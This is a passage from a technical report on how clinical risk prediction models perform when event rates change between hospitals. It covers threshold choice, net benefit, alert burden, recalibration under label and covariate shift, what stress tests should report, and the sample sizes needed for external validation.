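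The same correction would be a serious mistake if covariate shift had raised the event rate and the original predictions were still right. The system would then alert for patients with a true risk as low as 1.7%, and alerts at that risk would produce 57 false alarms per event.

### Where the 10% comes from

Whether 602 alerts are too many depends on what a false alarm and a missed event cost. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the standard calculation. Let *H* be the harm of a false alarm, compared with leaving a patient without the event alone. Let *B* be the benefit of a true alert, which is the harm of a missed event minus the harm that remains when staff catch it. For a patient with risk *p*, an alert has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile if the benefit is at least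 as large as the harm, which is the case when

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Their example is the choice of surgery for an ovarian tumor. They estimate that severe illness or death follows in 95% of cancers that the model misses, 15% of those it detects, and 5% of benign tumors treated as cancer. So *B* is 80, *H* is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. These inputs are rough, and patients may weigh the outcomes differently from their doctors.

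The formula does not include the event rate. If a false alarm and a missed event do as much harm in the second hospital as in the first, and the model is calibrated, the threshold should stay at 10%. Adjusting it to 41% for the higher event rate would mean accepting only 1.4 false alarms for each true one instead of nine, even though the harms had not changed.

This argument works only if the 10% threshold came from a judgment about harms, and often it did not. Wynants and colleagues criticize researchers who choose thresholds by a statistical rule, such as maximizing Youden's index. In the continuous example, that rule selects a score of 0.75, where the predicted risk of a calibrated model equals the event rate. The threshold would therefore be 5% in the first hospital and 25% in the second, which implies that a missed event is as bad as 19 false alarms in the first but only three in the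 second. Another common rule, minimizing the number of misclassified patients, treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. In the ovarian data, it gave a threshold of 31% and a sensitivity of 88%, compared with 98% at the 6% threshold.

A hospital that chose a 10% threshold because it produced a tolerable number of alerts has no reason to use the same threshold for a new cohort. It needs to decide what it wanted the threshold to achieve.

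### When the frozen model is worse than no model

Net benefit puts true alerts and false alarms on one scale, using the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = true alerts / *N* − (false alarms / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.1 is equivalent to finding 100 events per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a true positive.

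In the second hospital, the frozen model has a net benefit of 0.150 − 0.079/9 = 0.141, and the recalibrated model has 0.233 − 0.370/9 = 0.192. Without a model, alerting staff about no patients has a net benefit of 0, and alerting them about every patient has 0.250 − 0.750/9 = 0.167. The frozen model therefore has a lower net benefit than alerting staff about every patient, even though its AUROC is still 0.86.

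The same model was useful in the first hospital, where its net benefit was 0.019, compared with −0.056 for assessing everybody. Assessing everybody becomes better than assessing nobody when the event rate exceeds the threshold, here 10%. Above an event rate of about 20%, assessing everybody is also better than using the frozen model, because the model gives no alert for too many patients whose true risk is well above 10%.

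A model whose predictions match the observed frequencies at every level of risk does at least as well as alerting about everybody or alerting about nobody. The patients it flags have the event at least as often as the threshold requires, so alerting about them is no worse than alerting about nobody. The patients it doesn't flag have the event less often than that, so alerting about everybody would be no improvement. The model needs some discrimination to do better than both policies.

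### Net benefit in 132 validations

Frozen models often fail this test in practice. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) applied 104 published models for cardiovascular disease to patients from clinical trials. They ran 158 validations and could calculate net benefit in 132 of them. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was below that of the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one. They tried thresholds from half the cohort's event rate to twice that rate, then updated the models and tried again.

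| Share of validations in which the model was harmful | Threshold at half the event rate | Threshold equal to the event rate | Threshold at twice the event rate | Anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| New intercept | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| New intercept and slope | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients refitted | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

A new intercept was enough when the threshold equaled the event rate, but it helped little when the threshold was half or twice that rate. A new intercept cannot correct the calibration slope, which had a median of 0.64. The need for a new slope also varied by disease. According to the project's final report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a new intercept removed a median of 81% of the calibration error in models for acute heart failure but only 23% in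 models for chronic heart failure, which had a median slope of 0.46.

Gulati and colleagues advise using a typical model only for decisions where the threshold is close to the average risk, particularly if nobody can update the model. That advice is hard to follow when the event rate changes. A threshold of 10% is twice the event rate in the first hospital, which puts it above the range where these models were safest, and less than half the event rate in the second, which puts it below that range.

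The 91% figure probably exaggerates the danger because it counts any shortfall, however small, at any threshold in the range. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that a model they label harmful may be beneficial at the thresholds that matter to doctors. Trial participants also tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank by risk. However, the updated models may look better than they are, because the researchers seem to have updated and tested them on the same patients. The study also doesn't separate the causes of poor performance, so it doesn't show how much harm a higher event rate does by itself.

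### Thresholds set by an alert budget

Many hospitals choose the threshold that produces as many alerts as their staff can handle. The threshold then depends on the patients used to set it.

Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, tested such budgets on models that warn of low blood pressure during surgery. For each alert rule, Zhao chose the threshold that caught the most episodes in one group of patients while keeping false alerts within a budget, such as 0.25 per hour. Zhao then applied these thresholds unchanged to 506 other patients at the same hospital in Seoul. With the 0.25 budget, the machine-learning models produced between 0.15 and 0.23 false alerts per hour. Some of the shortfall was to be expected, because Zhao tried only 31 candidate thresholds and chose one within the budget. The unused budget still matters, because even the best rules caught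 only 16.3% of episodes.

The total alert rate was 0.44 to 0.53 per hour, about twice the false-alert budget. The budget did not count repeated alerts or alerts during an episode that had already begun, but both would still interrupt an anesthetist.

A threshold can exceed its limit on new data even when the hospital stays the same. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies software that suppresses false alarms in intensive care, with thresholds chosen to keep a measure of risk within a limit. With a limit of 2%, the simplest method found a threshold in 13 of 15 runs, but only six of those 13 stayed within the limit on new data. A more cautious method, which left a margin for chance, found a threshold in only six runs. All six stayed within the limit, but they suppressed 12% of false alarms, compared with 37% for the simplest method. The strictest method never found an acceptable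 threshold.

A margin of that kind doesn't allow for a different event rate. In the continuous example, a hospital with a budget of 131 alerts per 1,000 patients would choose the 10% threshold in the first cohort and get 229 alerts per 1,000 in the second. If the budget counted only false alarms, the hospital would allow 101 per 1,000 and get 79 in the second cohort. Under covariate shift, false alarms can also exceed the budget, as they did in the two-group model. So to predict whether it will stay within budget, a hospital needs to know why the event rate is higher and whether its budget limits all alerts or only false alarms.

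Alerting clinicians about a fixed number of the highest-ranked patients each day would make the workload predictable. Recalibrating the model would not change which patients are on the list. However, the risk at which patients drop off the list would vary from day to day, and the hospital would need a recalibrated model to know what that risk is.

### Should scarce staff time raise the threshold?

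The table shows the results of different staffing levels in the second hospital if staff always assess the highest-risk patients. Each alert takes 5 minutes, and net benefit is calculated at a threshold of 10%.

| Alerts per 1,000 patients | Assessment time | True risk at the cut-off | Missed events | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 11 hours | 60% | 150 | 0.097 |
| 229 | 19 hours | 41% | 100 | 0.141 |
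| 602 | 50 hours | 10% | 17 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | None | 0 | 0.167 |

A hospital that keeps alerts at the first hospital's level misses 150 of its 250 events. Eight more hours of assessment would add as much net benefit as finding 44 more events with no false alarms. The next 31 hours would add the equivalent of another 51 events, so the gain per hour falls by about 70%. Going beyond 602 alerts would reduce net benefit, because the additional patients have a risk below 10%.

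In the table, the frozen model has a lower net benefit than assessing everyone, but assessing everyone takes 83 hours. If staff have only 19 hours, the frozen model already selects the 229 patients with the highest predicted risk, and recalibration would not improve the selection. Choosing 229 patients at random would give a net benefit of only 0.038.

The harm of a false alarm can reasonably include the delay it causes other patients when care is scarce. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, unnecessary referrals delay treatment for patients who need it. In their ovarian example, doubling the harm of a false positive from 5 to 10 would raise the threshold from 6% to 11%. A higher event rate can also increase the harm of a false alarm on a ward, because a nurse who answers one is more likely to be keeping a deteriorating patient waiting. Too many alerts may also make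 staff slower to respond to all of them, although the evidence is mixed.

Raising the threshold because staff are short hides the shortage. At a threshold of 60%, a patient with a 50% risk gets no alert, just like a patient for whom an alert would be pointless. The threshold may also stay in place after the hospital hires more nurses. It seems better to set one threshold based on the harms and separately record how many patients above it the staff cannot reach.

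Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, provide formulas for the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with limited resources, which they call the "realized net benefit". In their example, a hypothetical model recommends admission to intensive care. A fixed limit, such as three available beds, reduces the realized net benefit. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, with a larger penalty for each false positive. With this option, the threshold rises only once the ordinary beds are full.

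Limited capacity can also affect the choice of model. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compares the second version of Epic's sepsis model (AUROC 0.826) with another model (AUROC 0.806). The two models' curves cross when the share of sepsis cases caught is plotted against the threshold. The paper uses the pair to illustrate that the model with the higher AUROC is not always more effective in a given workflow.

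### Comparing models over a range of event rates

A hospital group may have to choose a model before it knows the event rate at each site. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a score for this purpose. The user states the relative harm of the two errors and the lowest and highest plausible event rates. The score is the model's average net benefit over that range, after correcting its predictions for each event rate by the label-shift formula. (This version of net benefit gives credit for true negatives instead of subtracting false alarms, which makes no difference to comparisons between models at the same event rate.)

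In the continuous example, the threshold is 10%, and the equivalent cut-off on the original scale falls from 10% to 1.7% as the event rate rises from 5% to 25%. Within this range of event rates, patients with original predictions above 10% always get an alert and those below 1.7% never do, so only calibration between those two points affects the decisions. The method therefore replaces any prediction above 10% with 10% and any below 1.7% with 1.7%, then calculates a version of the log score, a standard measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions most.

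The average gives equal weight to equal distances in log-odds. Between event rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000, whereas an ordinary average would put nearly all the weight above that rate.

The paper also proves that the AUROC of a calibrated model is a kind of average accuracy over different event rates. But the model's scores determine how much weight each event rate gets, so the weights differ between two models tested on the same patients, and the user doesn't choose them. The AUROC also ignores miscalibration. In public data from US intensive care units, a model for death in hospital had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for white patients, yet it was less accurate for African American patients when the researchers compared the groups at equal death rates. The model was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and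 almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The researchers caution that the African American group was too small for firm conclusions.

The new score has limitations too. It assumes label shift and that each hospital will know its event rate and correct the predictions accordingly. It therefore measures how well a model could do after correction, and a frozen model may do much worse. The harms must also be fixed in advance. They could vary with the event rate, but the researchers found the resulting formulas too opaque to be practical.

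## What a stress test should report

A stress test shows how a frozen model performs when the event is more common. Researchers can run it on a new cohort or alter an existing one to imitate a higher event rate. The method matters because each alteration builds in an assumption about why the rate is higher.

### Ways to raise the event rate

The most realistic test uses a real external cohort. Riley and colleagues say its patients should represent the setting where a hospital plans to use the model. They also want researchers to report how closely the new cohort resembles the development cohort, because good results in similar patients do not show that the model works in different ones. A real cohort includes every difference between hospitals, from the patients to the laboratory equipment, so the test shows their total effect without identifying which differences caused it. For the same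 reason, the result may not hold at another hospital with the same event rate.

Resampling by outcome isolates label shift, so sensitivity, specificity and AUROC change only by chance. To raise the first hospital's event rate from 5% to 25%, researchers could count each patient with the event five times and each patient without it 0.79 times. The antibiotic-resistance test at a 40% resistance rate used the same principle. Repeating this at many event rates can show how calibration, PPV and net benefit would change, but not whether patients at a real hospital with a higher event rate would look the same. It also adds no information about patients with the event, because the 250 weighted events still come from 50 people.

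Reweighting by patient characteristics isolates covariate shift. In the two-group example, researchers would count each high-risk patient six times and each low-risk patient 0.44 times. With many characteristics, they can train a second model to distinguish the cohorts and give more weight to patients who resemble those in the new hospital. This requires the new patients' characteristics but not their outcomes, so a hospital can do it without waiting for events. Reweighting cannot detect a change in risk among patients with the same characteristics, and it fails if the new hospital has kinds of patients that the old cohort lacks. The results can also depend on a small number of patients. In the example, 100 high-risk patients represent 600, so chance alone gives the projected 246 true alerts a 95% interval of about 188 to 304.

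Researchers can isolate the effect of a change in measurement by keeping the same patients and predictions and changing only the outcome definition, as Dutta and colleagues did with three definitions of sepsis. The records must be detailed enough to apply each definition. This comparison does not show which definition best identifies the patients who need treatment, or what happens when two hospitals apply the same definition differently.

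A real change in risk is harder to imitate, because nobody knows which additional patients would have had the event. Researchers can simulate new outcomes by assuming that every patient's odds rise by the same factor, but the result then depends on that assumption.

The table applies three of these methods to the first hospital's data, with the threshold fixed at 10%.

| Method of raising the event rate from 5% to 25% | Alerts per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Missed events | Calibration intercept |
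|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample by outcome | 252 | 47 | 45 | 1.85 |
| Reweight by characteristics | 600 | 354 | 4 | 0 |
| Raise every patient's odds 21-fold | 100 | 6 | 156 | 3.04 |

A 21-fold rise in odds is unlikely, but the table shows that a "test at a 25% event rate" means little unless the researchers say how they produced that rate. A useful stress test would run the frozen model on a real cohort, then apply the artificial methods to see which comes closest to the observed result.

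### A kidney disease model that failed for other reasons

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a stress test in which several things changed at once. Eniolade trained five types of model to detect chronic kidney disease on data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, and then applied them to 97 hospital patients in Boston. Prevalence was lower in Boston, whereas this report considers a move to a cohort with a higher event rate.

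| | Indian test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 61 | 97 |
| Prevalence | about 62.5% | 23.7% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Calibration error (average gap between predicted and observed risk) | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

Eniolade calls the difference in prevalence the most direct cause of the calibration error, reasoning that a model trained where 62.5% of patients have the disease will predict risks near 62.5%. But a model that predicted 62.5% for everyone in Boston would have a calibration error of only 0.39.

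Label shift cannot explain the result either. The odds of disease in Boston were 0.19 times those in the Indian data. If a model's predictions were correct in India, a change of this size could make them wrong by at most 40 percentage points, as when the model predicts 70% and the true risk is 30%. All five models had larger calibration errors than that, and the lowest confidence limit for any of them was 0.59, or 59 percentage points.

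These models should have been affected much less than that. A model that separates patients perfectly and is well calibrated gives predictions close to 0% or 100%, and multiplying the odds barely changes them. A predicted 99% would become 95%, and a predicted 1% would become 0.2%. The AUROC would have stayed at 1.00. Covariate shift would not have made correct predictions wrong either.

The models seem to have predicted kidney disease for almost everyone. Near-certain predictions of disease for every patient would give a calibration error of 0.76, and four of the five models had an error of 0.75 or 0.76. Eniolade also used conformal prediction to turn each model's output into a set of possible diagnoses that should include the right one for 90% of patients. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient a single diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had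 the disease.

Missing data are part of the explanation. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, including appetite, swelling of the feet and several urine findings. Eniolade filled each gap with the typical value from the Indian training data, so these features had the same value for every Boston patient and could not help rank them.

But the remaining features included creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function that Eniolade had used to decide which Boston patients had kidney disease, so a model that used it properly should have ranked patients far better than chance. Perhaps some inputs did not mean the same thing in both datasets. The Indian data grade urine albumin from 0 to 5, with higher grades indicating worse kidney damage, whereas a normal blood albumin level is about 4 grams per deciliter. Eniolade took albumin from Boston's laboratory records without specifying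 whether it was measured in urine or blood. If it was blood albumin, the models would have treated healthy patients' normal values as signs of serious kidney damage.

The outcome definition may differ too. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease only after kidney function has been low for at least three months, but the Boston label came from one hospital admission, so it could include patients with a temporary kidney injury.

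Two more tests on the Indian patients would have helped separate these causes. Reweighting the patients to a prevalence of 23.7% would have shown the effect of label shift alone, and replacing the same seven features with typical values would have shown the effect of the missing data alone.

Eniolade states that the Boston data are a small demonstration set, with only 23 cases of kidney disease, and that the results do not estimate performance in a real hospital. The study shows that near-perfect results on one dataset can disappear on another, but it provides little evidence about the effect of prevalence.

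Eniolade also scored the models on eight criteria for clinical readiness, and no model got more than 4 of the 16 points. Logistic regression got two of its points because the study's code was public and two for giving most patients a single diagnosis, even though that diagnosis was wrong for three quarters of them. None of the criteria concerned the number of alerts or missed cases.

### Correcting PPV for a different event rate

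Some researchers adjust the results of an external test to remove the effect of the event rate. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) did this in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* for an alarm developed in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Every five minutes, their model estimates the risk that a patient's circulation will fail within eight hours. They tested a compact 17-variable version on 9,040 intensive care patients in Boston. Circulatory failure followed within eight hours for 3.1% of predictions in Bern and 1.8% in Boston, so the event rate fell here too.

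To compare PPVs fairly despite this difference, Hyland and colleagues multiplied the number of false alarms in Boston by

*s* = (1 / Bern event rate − 1) / (1 / Boston event rate − 1)

The expression 1/rate − 1 is the number of predictions without an event for each one with an event. This was about 31 in Bern and 55 in Boston, so *s* is 0.57. The corrected PPV is:

corrected PPV = true alarms / (true alarms + *s* × false alarms)

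For example, if 30 of every 100 alarms in Boston were true, the correction would count the 70 false alarms as 40 and raise the PPV from 30% to 43%.

The researchers had to change the formula for the complete alarm system, which stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. With this silencing, the share of alarms followed by an event depends on more than the event rate per prediction. The researchers therefore ran a system that raised alarms at random, with the same silencing rule, on each hospital's data, and used the area under its precision-recall curve in place of the event rate.

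The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the event rate changes but the alarm rates among patients with the event and among patients without it do not. It therefore leaves the true alarms unchanged and scales all false alarms by the same factor. If Boston's event rate was lower because its patients were less ill, a Boston cohort with Bern's event rate would also contain more patients who looked ill but did not have the event. That cohort would produce more false alarms than the formula assumes, so the corrected PPV would be too high.

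Hyland and colleagues conclude that performance declined only slightly in Boston. For PPV, this conclusion relies on the correction, which cannot separate the effect of the event rate from the effects of other differences, such as blood pressure readings being available about once an hour in Boston but every two minutes in Bern.

Corrected PPV is useful for judging whether a model works as well in another hospital. It does not predict how many alarms will be true for nurses in Boston, who would have to answer all 70 false alarms, not 40. Hyland and colleagues included the uncorrected curves in a supplement. A stress test should give the corrected and uncorrected results equal prominence.

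### The reporting list

A hospital needs to know what went wrong, how much work the alerts would create and whether a correction would help. ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, provides real figures for much of the list. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate their guidance on performance measures with a validation of ADNEX on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumor.

1. **Event rates in both cohorts, with the outcome definition, time window and unit.** Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the event became more common or the researchers counted it differently.

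2. **The distribution of predicted risks, separately for patients with and without the event.** Riley and colleagues show these distributions for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The average log-odds correspond to a risk of 15% among patients who died and 2.5% among those who survived. Showing the same distributions for the development cohort would let readers check for label shift.

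3. **AUROC, with a confidence interval.** It shows whether the model still ranks patients well, which recalibration cannot fix. For ADNEX, it was 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93).

4. **Calibration intercept, slope and curve, with confidence intervals.** ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) and a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). Its predictions were too low on average, but their spread was about right. A significance test is a poor substitute for the curve, since it can miss serious errors in a small cohort and detect trivial ones in a very large cohort.

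5. **Sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold.** Comparing them with the development values shows whether the label-shift formulas for alerts can be trusted. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%.

6. **Alerts, false alarms and missed events per 100 patients and, for repeated predictions, per patient-day.** For every 100 women, ADNEX would flag 65, of whom 18 had a benign tumor, and miss 2 with a malignant one. Hyland and colleagues report one alarm per patient every 16 hours in Bern, of which 30% were true. That is 1.5 alarms per patient-day, about one of them false.

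7. **The same results after recalibration and at other thresholds.** One version should keep the threshold at the same predicted risk, and another should move it so that the system flags the same patients as before. The researchers should test the recalibrated model on patients they did not use to recalibrate it.

8. **Net benefit, compared with alerting about everybody and about nobody.** At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, while treating every tumor as malignant would have a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to finding about 1.4 more malignant tumors per 100 women without any additional false alarms. Such a small gain may seem surprising for a model with an AUROC of 0.91, but when half the tumors are malignant and the threshold is only 10%, treating all of them as malignant is already a reasonable policy.

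9. **The likely cause of the different event rate, and the evidence for it.** If researchers cannot identify the cause, they should say so and show results under more than one assumption.

ADNEX also shows why accuracy alone is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a recalibrated model. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its calibration and net benefit did not get worse, and sensitivity rose. But specificity and PPV fell, and summary measures such as accuracy and F1 became much worse. The original predictions were too low and had kept some women below the 10% threshold, so correcting them produced more alerts.

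The kidney study suggests also listing which inputs were missing and how the researchers filled them in. Separate results for important patient groups are useful too, especially if the new hospital treats more of those patients. The full version of the Bern alarm had a PPV of 8% in neurosurgical patients and 30% in the others, so an intensive care unit with many neurosurgical patients should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

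### What guidelines already require

Three documents cover much of this list. TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline, specifies what a paper about a prediction model should contain. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging the quality of such studies and whether their results are likely to be biased. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) recommends which performance measures to use.

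| Item | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | Van Calster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition and time window | Required | Reviewers judge whether they are appropriate | Not covered |
| Comparison with the development cohort | Required for outcomes and important predictors | Not covered | Not covered |
| Predicted risks by outcome | Not specified | Not specified | Essential |
| AUROC and calibration | Researchers choose and justify measures | Given as examples | Essential |
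| Sensitivity and specificity | Not specified | Not specified | Optional |
| Alerts per patient-day | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Results after recalibration | Required if researchers update the model | Not specified | Shown in an example |
| Net benefit | Clinical utility given as an example | Given as an example | Essential |
| Cause of a different event rate | Differences between cohorts, but not their effects | Not specified | Not specified |

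The largest gap in the three documents is alert burden. A study could follow all of them and still not report enough for a hospital to estimate how many nurses it needs to respond to alerts. None of them requires researchers to investigate why the event rate changed, although TRIPOD+AI requires them to report much of the information readers would need to do so themselves.

Van Calster and colleagues make sensitivity, specificity and PPV optional because these measures are not "proper". A measure is proper if a model with the correct probabilities is expected to score at least as well as any other model. At a 10% threshold, a model with wrong probabilities can have higher specificity or accuracy than the correct one, as ADNEX did before recalibration. This is a good reason not to choose a model by these measures, but a hospital still needs staff to respond to alerts, so a stress test should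 report alert counts alongside net benefit.

Under PROBAST+AI, if researchers used methods such as resampling to correct for a rare event, reviewers should check whether they evaluated the model on data without that correction. A stress test that varies the event rate should therefore also report the result at the cohort's natural rate and label the other results as scenarios. Reviewers should also check whether every predictor would be available when a hospital used the model, since seven were not in the kidney study.

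Legal requirements are a weaker safeguard, at least according to Moons and colleagues, who describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated. They developed PROBAST+AI and propose that regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, use it to assess software submitted for approval as a medical device. A regulator that adopted it would still need to ask about alert burden separately.

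### Why 100 events may not be enough

A common rule is that an external validation needs at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* tests this rule by simulating validations of a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. About 22% of patients in the model's development cohort had a clot. The simulations assumed that the new patients were similar to that cohort and that the model was well calibrated.

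| Measure | Average width of 95% interval with about 100 events | With about 200 events | Events needed for a chosen precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 85 for a width of 0.1 |
| Observed divided by expected events | 0.35 | 0.25 | 302 for an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 531 for an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1 |

With 100 events, a model whose true calibration slope is 1 would typically have an interval for that slope from about 0.77 to 1.23. Researchers could not tell whether its predictions were somewhat too extreme, about right or somewhat not extreme enough. Narrowing the interval to 0.9 to 1.1 would take 2,430 patients. In a real validation of a model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, the interval for the model's slope ran from 0.48 to 1.32 even with 185 events.

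The number of events alone is a poor guide to how precisely calibration can be estimated, because precision also depends on the number of patients without the event. At an event rate of 5%, 100 events come with 1,900 other patients, but at 25% they come with only 300. A hospital where the event is common will therefore reach 100 events sooner, but with less information about calibration. In one set of simulations, 100 events were enough for a confidence interval 0.4 wide for the calibration slope when a typical patient's risk was 5%, but more than 300 were needed when it was above 40%.

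The spread of predicted risks also matters. If nearly all patients have similar predictions, the data provide little information about whether high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In the simulations with the narrowest spread, the interval for the calibration slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. This could be a problem in intensive care if nearly every patient has a high predicted risk.

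The paper recommends calculating the sample size for each study by simulation:

1. Choose a likely distribution of predicted risks in the new cohort, and assume how well calibrated the model will be there.
2. Decide how narrow the confidence interval for each measure should be.
3. Simulate several hundred cohorts of a given size and calculate the average width of the intervals.
4. Change the size and repeat until all the intervals are narrow enough.

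The first step requires an assumption about why the event rate will differ. Covariate shift changes the distribution of predicted risks, while a uniform rise in risk changes only the calibration intercept. Label shift changes both. Researchers who do not know the cause could do the calculation for each possibility and use the largest answer, or collect a small pilot sample first. The method is designed to give the desired interval width on average, so many individual studies will still get a wider interval.

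A sample large enough to measure calibration may still be too small to estimate the number of missed events precisely. If the two-group model catches 82 of 100 observed events, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 74% to 90%. At an event rate of 25%, that corresponds to between 26 and 64 missed events per 1,000 patients. Halving the width of this range would take about 400 events. For alerts per patient-day, researchers should calculate the interval by resampling whole patients instead of individual predictions, because a patient scored every 15 minutes for a week contributes 672 predictions that are far from independent.
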